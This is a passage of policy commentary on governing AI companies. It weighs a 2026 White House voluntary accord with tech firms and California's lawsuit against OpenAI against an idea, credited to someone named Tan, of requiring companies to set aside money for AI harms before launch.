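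Trump was more willing to support inspection. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Outside auditors could make a later agreement to slow down easier to check, but a company that fell behind could abandon a voluntary promise just when it mattered most. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November comes closer to Tan's idea of making a company pay for its own failures. However, a court can act only after the harm, and Tan wants the money in place before the launch.
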